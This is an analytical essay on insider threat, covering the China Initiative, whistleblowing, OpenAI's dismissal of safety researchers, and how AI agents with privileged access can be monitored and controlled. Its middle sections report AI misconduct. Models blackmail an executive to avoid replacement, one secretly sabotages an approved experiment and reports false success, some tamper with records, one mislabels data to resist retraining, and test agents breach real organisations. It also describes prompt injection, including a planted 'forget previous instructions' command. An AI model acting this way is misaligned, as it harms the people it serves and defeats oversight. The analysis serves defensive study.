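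Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in February 2022. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutors' work and that his review had found no sign of bias in their decisions. But he conceded that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. He said the department would continue to prosecute Chinese espionage. Weeks earlier, FBI director Christopher Wray had said that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology.

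The 90% figure does not by itself prove bias, since the programme was about China and China's services do approach people with family there. But the threat does not justify judging people by origin. If one in 1,000 scientists of Chinese origin were hostile, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest, the rate would be ten times higher, but 999 of every 1,000 scientists of Chinese origin would still be loyal. Watching that group would also miss people like Benjamin Bishop and Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt who sold secrets to Chinese intelligence.

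Suspicion probably drives away a lot of talent, though the loss is hard to measure. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the pandemic and anti-Asian violence had also made their lives harder. Even one departure can matter. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of Communist ties. It held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

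### Whistleblowing and leaking

Suspicion also affects what loyal people are willing to report. In 31% of the insider attacks in one study of the financial sector, someone else, most often a co-worker, had specific information about the plans. Shaw and Sellers note that colleagues hesitate to report because they fear retribution or don't want to wreck someone's career. Jack Teixeira's unit withheld what it knew for similar reasons.

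Reporting wrongdoing by the organisation itself is harder still. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger, and leaking means giving information to someone who is not authorised to have it. An employee who sends a newspaper classified proof of a crime does both. Taking the same proof to an inspector general is whistleblowing but not leaking, because the inspector general is authorised to receive it. An employee who passes on a product plan to impress a friend is only leaking, since the plan reveals no wrongdoing or danger.

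A protected channel lets employees take a concern to someone who may lawfully see the evidence and can act on it, and their employer may not punish them for using it. An American intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Classified information stays among people cleared to see it, and the employee has less reason to approach a reporter.

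Such channels work only if employees trust them. A presidential directive barred retaliation against intelligence employees in 2012, including retaliation through their clearances, but Congress did not extend equivalent protection to contractors until 2018. Edward Snowden, a contractor, therefore had a lawful channel in 2013 but little protection if he used it. No one can know whether he would have used a better one. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for weeks after the inspector general had found it credible.

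AI companies' secrets are commercial, so these rules do not cover them. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts (printed in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). Since January 2026 a California law has protected employees who work on the most serious AI risks when they report those risks to state or federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not cover reports to independent evaluators.

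A single dismissal can also involve both whistleblowing and leaking. OpenAI fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo about poor security, and *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* reports his account that the company told him this memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. If so, OpenAI punished him partly for using the kind of internal channel that a company should want its staff to use.

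### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They had been arguing for limits on AI designs that hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had allowed to investigate how its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

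The most detailed account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the Hugging Face logs, denies passing confidential information to reporters.

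OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company describes "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had made public, and says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not disclosed the other reasons, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

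Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source of the article and say it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak was dealing with METR as part of his job, under policies the company was still writing. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. The company told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

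The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason he was fired was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing the cause had been only "a badly executed investigation" by tired and paranoid people.

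The three researchers may have broken a communication rule even if they had nothing to do with the article. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, because many security-conscious people use them, but they also erase evidence that might have cleared the sender. The case of the engineer accused of bugging a conference room suggests that OpenAI had good reason to worry about its secrets. But outsiders cannot judge whether the penalty was fair without knowing what information the three mishandled and which rule they broke. Zvi accepts in the critical commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence.

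The researchers said they were neither blowing the whistle nor leaking, because talking to outsiders was part of their work. Whistleblower law fits such cases poorly, so clear rules from the employer matter more. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, Anthropic staff should share information with METR's evaluators except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models, so employees don't have to guess what they can share.

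The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. All three writers support AI whistleblowers and are not neutral, but employees may well reach the same conclusion.

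OpenAI has since let four outside organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, says that one of them, Apollo Research, may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The restriction protects the company's secrets, but an unapproved employee who fears the company would have to let it know that they wanted to talk before they could discuss anything substantive with Apollo.

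## Whether AI agents behave like insiders

Organisations now give AI agents much of the same access as people. Fair pay, a considerate manager and a safe way to confess can help keep a person loyal, but these measures don't apply to agents. Specialists in personnel security, AI testing and intelligence history have each argued that agents are insiders too. Agents do have an insider's access, but it is less clear whether they also behave like disloyal people, and most of the evidence comes from simulations.

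### Access, discretion and opacity

Martin and Mercer say their definition of an insider works equally well with "entity" in place of "person". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion from the US definition, which requires only authorised access and an action that damages national security, on purpose or not. The Pentagon already runs AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and staff can use it to build agents that work with sensitive unclassified data. Most US insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could follow them without checking its AI agents.

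Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from agents "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The US definition of insider threat includes unwitting harm, so a faulty backup program that leaked a secret file would also meet it. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for this kind of misbehaviour and so has an interest in the testing they recommend. They concede that a model that misbehaves in a controlled test won't necessarily do so in use.

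Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, treats an AI system as a counterintelligence concern only when it has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what the institution believes, while its workings remain hard to inspect. Graves classes wrong answers as an accuracy problem and flaws that let hackers in as a cybersecurity problem. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI co-workers would help draft key judgements within a couple of years. An agent in that job would choose which reports an analyst saw.

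Graves compares this position to Kim Philby's. Philby stole secrets, but he also worked where British intelligence turned raw information into judgements about the Soviet Union. An AI agent could distort such judgements without any motive, and an agency that found out six months later would have to decide which ones to reopen. This is a better reason to involve counterintelligence than the broad definition, because repairing the software would not undo the harm.

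### How agents compare with human insiders

Martin and Mercer list several characteristics on which human insiders differ. Of these, access applies most easily to agents. Organisations use agents because they can process far more material than people can, so agents tend to have broad access. An agent can also gain more access, for instance by telling an administrator that it can't finish a task without more permissions.

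It is less clear whether AI agents can be as covert as human insiders. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than people, because they work faster and their training data probably includes every known insider case. But an organisation can record everything an agent does and rerun it in the same situation, which nobody could do with a human spy such as Aldrich Ames. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

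Intent is the hardest element of insider threat to apply to AI agents. Martin and Mercer look for it in a system's design, its instructions, or unplanned behaviour, and they doubt that language models deceive the way people do. Many models write out their reasoning, but that text may not reflect what produced the action. A more practical approach is to change one condition at a time and compare how the agent behaves. If it breaks a rule only when doing so serves some goal, and then conceals the violation, random error is a poor explanation.

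Human insiders also differ in when they turn. An agent can go wrong before an organisation installs it, for example because someone tampered with its training data, or later, as developers keep rewriting its instructions. Martin and Mercer saw no clear equivalent of the employee who turns hostile just before leaving. They reasoned that current models are not self-aware and so are unlikely to become hostile solely because someone is about to switch them off. Within months, however, an experiment produced behaviour very similar to the kind they had considered unlikely.

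### Prompt injection

The remaining characteristic is outside influence. A hostile service recruits a clerk with money, flattery or threats, but an outsider may only need to put text where an AI agent will read it to redirect the agent. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which instructions its employer has authorized. In Martin and Mercer's example, the planted text is a command to a company's AI system to forget its previous instructions and hand over the salary details of all senior managers.

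The hospital in the earlier example might use an agent to answer patients' emails and give it permission to read records and send messages. If an email from a supposed patient instructed the agent to send somebody else's records, the agent might obey, and the hospital's access controls would allow it to read and send them. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent would be using its employer's authority on an outsider's behalf, which would make it a manipulated insider.

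In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

### The blackmail experiment of June 2025

Anthropic and outside researchers ran the experiment that bears on Martin and Mercer's point about leaving. They tested 16 models for what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model independently chooses a harmful action to achieve its goals. Seven of the models were Anthropic's, and the others came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

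Each model handled email for a fictional company and was instructed to promote American industrial competitiveness. The messages revealed that the company was abandoning that aim, that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to have the model replaced, and that he was having an affair. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, the researchers also discouraged milder responses by telling the models that the company's decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

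Most of the models blackmailed Johnson most of the time. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. Either one alone was enough to cause harmful behavior, VentureBeat reported, and some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goals. In another scenario, all 16 models leaked a military contractor's confidential documents at least some of the time. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% but did not eliminate it.

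The researchers also asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap makes any single score hard to interpret. If a model with those two rates recognised a test 20% of the time, its measured blackmail rate would be

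$$0.2 \times 6.5\% + 0.8 \times 55.1\% \approx 45\%$$

If the model recognised the test 90% of the time, the rate would be about 11%. The score would have fallen by three-quarters even though the model behaved no better when it took the situation to be real.

### Near-zero blackmail in 2026

Claude models now do far better on this test. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero.

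Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations, with almost no examples of a model using tools on its own, according to Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) in *Teaching Claude Why*. They argue that when the test put the model in an unfamiliar position, it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued with what AI systems usually do in such stories. In a post quoted by The Indian Express in *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, Anthropic blamed the blackmail threats on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

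Two results support this explanation. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training the model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. However, Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. For an organisation that has given an agent access, the cause matters less than whether the behaviour has gone.

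Some of the low scores are better evidence on that point than others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Its low score may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the test. Opus 4.5's score of zero is more reassuring because it had no training on such scenarios. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas had worked better than training on test-like scenarios, and with much less data.

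### New failures in simulations

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for other kinds of misbehaviour and found several. They put the models through invented workplace scenarios, usually 20 times each.

In one test, a model worked on a research project at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that its managers then approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. In one run it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a routine success, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Of the 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, once. Nine of these other models interfered openly in between 25% and 65% of runs, so their managers knew about it.

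In another scenario, a company founder asked each model to clean up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 tampered with them in 13, but in some runs it acted against the founder by sending warnings from his own laptop. An employer could reasonably worry about both behaviours, since an agent that tampers with the records is an accomplice to fraud, and one that sends warnings discloses private information on its own judgement.

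A third test comes closest to the harm Graves describes. Claude models had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when it was told that the correct label would help train such refusals away, and 16.7% of the time when it was told that the wrong label would. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequence. When the model could decline to answer, it still gave the wrong label 4.4% of the time. Models from other companies did better, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen cases that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

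These rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to bring them out. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still misbehave up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

### Whether models recognise tests

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so it behaved no better when it raised this possibility. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that partly translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool's output suggested that two recent Claude models believed they were in a test more often than their written answers showed.

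The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that it may be impossible to keep models from recognizing some tests. Testers care most about high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so the task alone can reveal that it is a test. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect what it calls an agentic insider threat. But this follows from its definition of such an agent as one that behaves correctly whenever anyone tests it.

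Real models are less consistent than that. Claude still resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it took for a test. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in 50 independent runs is

$$1 - 0.935^{50} \approx 0.97$$

A tester can put a model through the same temptation 50 times in an afternoon, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. But repetition would not expose a model that recognised every test and behaved well each time.

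### What agents have done in real systems

Outside simulations, the known cases mostly involve agents going too far in pursuit of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. This behavior is more like that of an employee who breaks a rule to meet a deadline than that of one who sells files. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

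Lynch and colleagues mention a case in which an agent published a personal attack on the person who had rejected its code from a software project, to make him change his mind. This looks like coercion, but the agent held no trusted position in the project, so it was acting as an outsider.

The most serious cases began in cybersecurity tests, in which models try to break into simulated systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment and then broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a testing partner's set-up had left a connection open, so the models reached those organisations without breaking out of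 the test environment.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes how differently the three models behaved. One stopped after concluding that it had reached a real system unrelated to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the system was probably real, and carried on, reaching several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

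A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light later. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried and failed eight times to quit, and then attacked a stranger's machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the machine might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it always said the machine was part of the exercise.

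Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and said none of the models had pursued aims of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account is more convincing, because a false statement about internet access explains why a model attacked a real system but doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was probably real.

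### Objections to the comparison

Sceptics object that the most alarming results come from contrived situations. The researchers who ran the 2025 experiment acknowledge that they forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and they had seen no such behaviour in real use. *Good Models, Bad Choices* adds that it took a skilled team to produce the blackmail, and takes this as a sign that current safety training mostly works. These are good reasons not to use the 96% figure to predict what an office assistant will do. They are weaker objections to the finding that models may do something they shouldn't when a task pushes them to, because the 2026 incidents happened on real systems without anyone trying to provoke them.

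Another objection is that agents mostly make mistakes, whereas counterintelligence deals with enemies. The known incidents largely support this. But employers also have to manage careless and manipulated people, and a victim loses the same data whether or not anyone meant harm. The distinction matters more in deciding how to respond. An agent that misunderstood its instructions may need clearer ones, but if an agent hid what it did, its own reports are also unreliable.

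Agents also lack most of a human spy's motives. Graves points out that money, ideology, coercion and ego do not lead them to betray anyone. The critical path from personal troubles to betrayal therefore has no obvious equivalent for agents, and an investigator can't look for unexplained cash. Fear of prison doesn't restrain an agent either. Martin and Mercer suggest decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary action, but in the 2025 experiment the prospect of replacement was one of the triggers for the blackmail. Decommissioning removes a bad agent, but there is little reason to expect the threat of it to make other agents behave better.

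### Ten thousand copies

Other differences, such as speed, could make agents more dangerous than people. Nathan Laatsch needed 40 to 60 minutes to copy many of his documents by hand. An agent that opened one file a second would open 4,000 personnel files in 67 minutes, and an analyst who reviewed alerts the next morning would be far too late to stop it.

The number of tasks matters as well. Suppose that a clerk and an agent each do something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks. A clerk who handles 20 tasks a day, 250 days a year, would do this about once in 20 years. A company whose agents handle a million tasks a day would have about ten cases a day.

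Copies also change the meaning of a base rate. If each of 10,000 employees independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, the organisation will almost certainly have some hostile insiders, usually about ten. If it instead runs 10,000 copies of one model, and that model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden flaw, the expected number of flawed insiders is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

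Copies of a model with the same flaw won't all misbehave at once, since they receive different instructions and material. Even in identical scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in only about half the runs. But planted text that redirects one copy may redirect every other copy that reads it, whereas a recruiter has to win over clerks one at a time. A developer who finds a flaw can also repair it in every copy, while discovering Ames did not make Robert Hanssen loyal.

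Nobody yet knows the base rate of misuse by AI agents, and figures for people are no guide to it. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, while the first three incidents in 141,006 test runs come to about one in 47,000. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to misuse access, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, and in the cybersecurity tests Anthropic had asked the models to break into something. To estimate a useful rate, an organisation would have to count how often its own agents could have misused their access and how often they did.

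## Managing AI agents that hold privileged access

Nobody knows how often AI agents misuse their access, but companies already have to decide what their agents may do. Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent that reads bug reports, rewrites faulty code, tests the result and deploys it to the live website, making 200 such changes a day. The agent holds privileged access because it can alter the software that handles customers' logins and payments, and one bad change could do as much damage as a hostile administrator.

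In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The partners are CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

The retailer's agent exceeds that limit. However, the same document explains at length how to control high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expected some organisations to go further. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also lists agents that develop and deploy software among the uses for which NIST may write guidelines. A company with nobody competent to check an agent's code should follow the stricter advice.

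### Identity and credentials

If the agent logs in with an engineer's account, the log will record its actions under her name, and the retailer can't revoke its access without revoking hers. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a central registry. Other systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. Booth and colleagues also propose linking each agent to the person it is acting for. The log could then show that the code agent deployed a change at a named engineer's request, and an investigator would know to examine both the agent and the instruction.

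Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an airline clerk, whose tasks an employer can list in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and they leave the question open. The retailer could grant permissions for each task. An agent fixing the search page would have access to the search code until it finished, and would have to request any other access. It would sometimes have to wait for a person to approve a request, but that delay is acceptable if it keeps the agent out of the payment system.

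Credentials should also expire quickly. A thief may be able to use a stolen year-long key for months, but a key that expires after 15 minutes is soon worthless. Expiry does less to restrain the agent itself, which gets a new credential with each task and, at one file a second, could read 900 files before each one expired. The retailer therefore also needs to limit how much the agent can do in a given time.

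Separate identities don't prevent outsiders from borrowing an agent's authority, as a customer did with Hardy's compiler. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent whose output other agents trust. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because the authorized agent took those actions. To prevent this, the company has to check at each request, not only when the agent starts up, whether the person or program behind the request has the right to make it.

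NIST has not yet produced a tested design that companies could copy. Its February paper consists mostly of questions and candidate standards, and it leaves out agents that come from untrusted outsiders. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a request for more. The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the paper used "AI".

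### Which actions need a person

Under the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The guidance suggests sorting actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. For the retailer, the result might look like this:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a private copy of the code | Yes | The agent may act alone |
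| Deploy a change to the search page | Yes, by restoring the old version | The agent may act alone once the change passes automatic tests |
| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | A person approves |
| Send customer data to another company | No | A person approves |
| Delete logs | Perhaps not | The request waits until a person has reviewed it |
| Change its own permissions | Yes, but perhaps too late | Forbidden |

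Small actions can be irreversible too. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore them. An agent could delete something important through several steps that each look routine, so the retailer has to consider their combined effect.

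Approval protects the retailer only if the approvers read what they approve. At ten minutes each, reading all 200 daily changes would take more than 33 hours, the full-time work of four people. They would soon start skimming, as tired guards did with the alarms at Y-12. If only ten changes a day needed approval, one person could read them in under two hours. A short list of actions that need approval is therefore safer than a long one, provided it includes the right actions.

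A careful approver can still make a mistake by relying on the agent's summary. If the agent describes a change to the login system as a spelling correction, someone who reads only the description will approve it. Separate software should show the approver which files changed and which systems they affect. The guidance gives no figure for how often people approve without reading. The retailer can measure its own rate by planting bad changes without warning the approvers, as it could with two human approvers.

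### Logs and revocation

The retailer needs a record of the agent's instructions, the tools it used and the changes it made, and the agent must not be able to edit that record. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a hostile employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, although the employee has no right to delete logs. If the agent had no access to the logs, the request to clean them up would fail however the employee worded it.

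Complete logs are hard to search because they are long and repetitive. They also mix the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its action, with the website's own record of a deployment, which doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. When the two disagree, the retailer should start with the website's record.

The retailer can cut the agent off by removing it from the registry, but must also cancel permissions that other systems have stored and stop any other agents it started. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that organisations need ways to halt agents mid-task. Halting the agent does not remove code it has already deployed, so if that code lets a stranger log in, the stranger will still have access.

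Revoking access can also disrupt the business. A serious flaw in a model may force the retailer to suspend every agent that runs on it, whereas dismissing one engineer leaves the others at work. Managers will hesitate to suspend the agents if the website can't operate without them. The retailer should therefore keep enough staff, or agents running on a different model, to maintain the site for a few days.

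### Rechecking the model after each update

A counterintelligence officer would accept all these controls and still want to know whether the agent deserved its access. Graves proposes that intelligence agencies create the post of AI counterintelligence officer to keep asking this question. This officer would work for the agency, not the model's supplier, and would have a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and enough technical knowledge to follow the work of model auditors. The officer would check which agents had used which data, which reports they had helped to write, and whether an agent behaved differently when the stakes were high. Graves expects most oddities the officer finds to have innocent explanations.

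The officer would also recheck models periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff. Some changes should prompt an immediate recheck, because an agent can change much faster than an employee. The retailer's supplier can replace the underlying model overnight while the agent keeps its name and permissions, and new instructions or tools can also change the agent's behaviour. The retailer should insist on advance notice of new versions and test each one before using it on the live site.

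Testing can rule out frequent misbehaviour more easily than rare misbehaviour. To be 95% confident that an agent does something seriously wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, the retailer would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure:

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

At 200 changes a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a serious fault every five days. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests, and that gaps in those tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

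Pistillo and colleagues therefore combine testing with continuous monitoring and with controls that should limit the harm if both fail. They want a model's reliability to be "a continuously validated operational condition" rather than a judgement made once at purchase. They also recommend setting rules in advance for which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, much as the 13 guidelines do for people, and for the containment, loss of authority and formal review that follow. The retailer might list tampering with logs, reporting a test that never ran, and using a credential outside the assigned task. This is good advice because managers who write the rules beforehand are less likely to excuse misconduct by a useful agent. But managers would soon abandon a rule that suspended every agent after one small anomaly, so an agent should lose only some of its permissions for lesser faults.

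### Who could have tampered with it

Information security staff would check that the retailer was running the model its supplier had released. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends cryptographic proof of this and a list of approved tools. These measures can reveal that someone swapped the software after its release. If someone had altered the training data earlier, the supplier would have released the resulting model as genuine, and the proof would still be valid.

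Counterintelligence investigators also ask who had both the opportunity and a reason to tamper with the agent. The retailer could draw up an access list, as investigators do after a leak, covering the supplier's staff, the companies that provided training data, the makers of the agent's tools, and the employees who write its instructions. The list would also include anyone who can file a bug report, because the agent reads those reports and they could contain a prompt injection.

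The retailer can vet its own employees and tools, but it has to take the supplier's word about training. Graves notes a similar division between AI developers, who can see the technical details, and intelligence agencies, which know what an enemy might want, and argues that AI counterintelligence has to connect the two. A government agency may be able to demand that, but an ordinary retailer, though it can ask for commitments in its contract, will rarely have enough bargaining power to inspect anything.

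### Evidence beyond the agent's own account

When a retailer's code agent reports that it fixed a bug and that every test passed, the retailer can check whether the tests ran, whether the agent edited them, and whether it opened files unrelated to the bug. These checks use evidence that the agent had no part in producing, so they serve the same purpose as recruiting a spy inside the opposing service to vouch for a source.

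Some ways of investigating an AI agent would be impossible with a person. The CIA let Aldrich Ames keep his access partly because revoking it might have warned him. The retailer can suspend its agent, preserve its instructions and memory, and run copies through the same task. But a copy may not repeat what the original did, because a model's output can vary between runs. If the harmful action had a 2% chance of recurring in each run, 50 runs would have a 64% chance of reproducing it at least once, and the retailer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. It would also need copies of the code and data as they were at the time. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the retailer can't preserve the model itself.

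Developers can also partly read a model's internal activity. Graves describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and Anthropic's translation tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. A reviewer who saw only its answer might have missed this. Graves accepts that this is not mind reading, but argues that institutions able to inspect a model will find it hard to justify not doing so. This argument applies more to developers than to the retailer, which probably can't see inside the model.

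If a reviewer treats every failure as proof of a bad model, and every pass as proof that the model recognised the test, no result can clear the model. The accusers of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector suspected of being a plant, faced a similar danger. The reviewer should decide beforehand what result would count in the model's favour. Replaying recorded bug reports from ordinary working days is a fairly good test, because little about them looks artificial. It is less useful for testing how a model would act in emergencies that have never happened.

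### Reviewers that run on the same model

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It recommends that agents check one another's output, that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a person also approve the riskiest actions. It does not say that the agents should run on different models.

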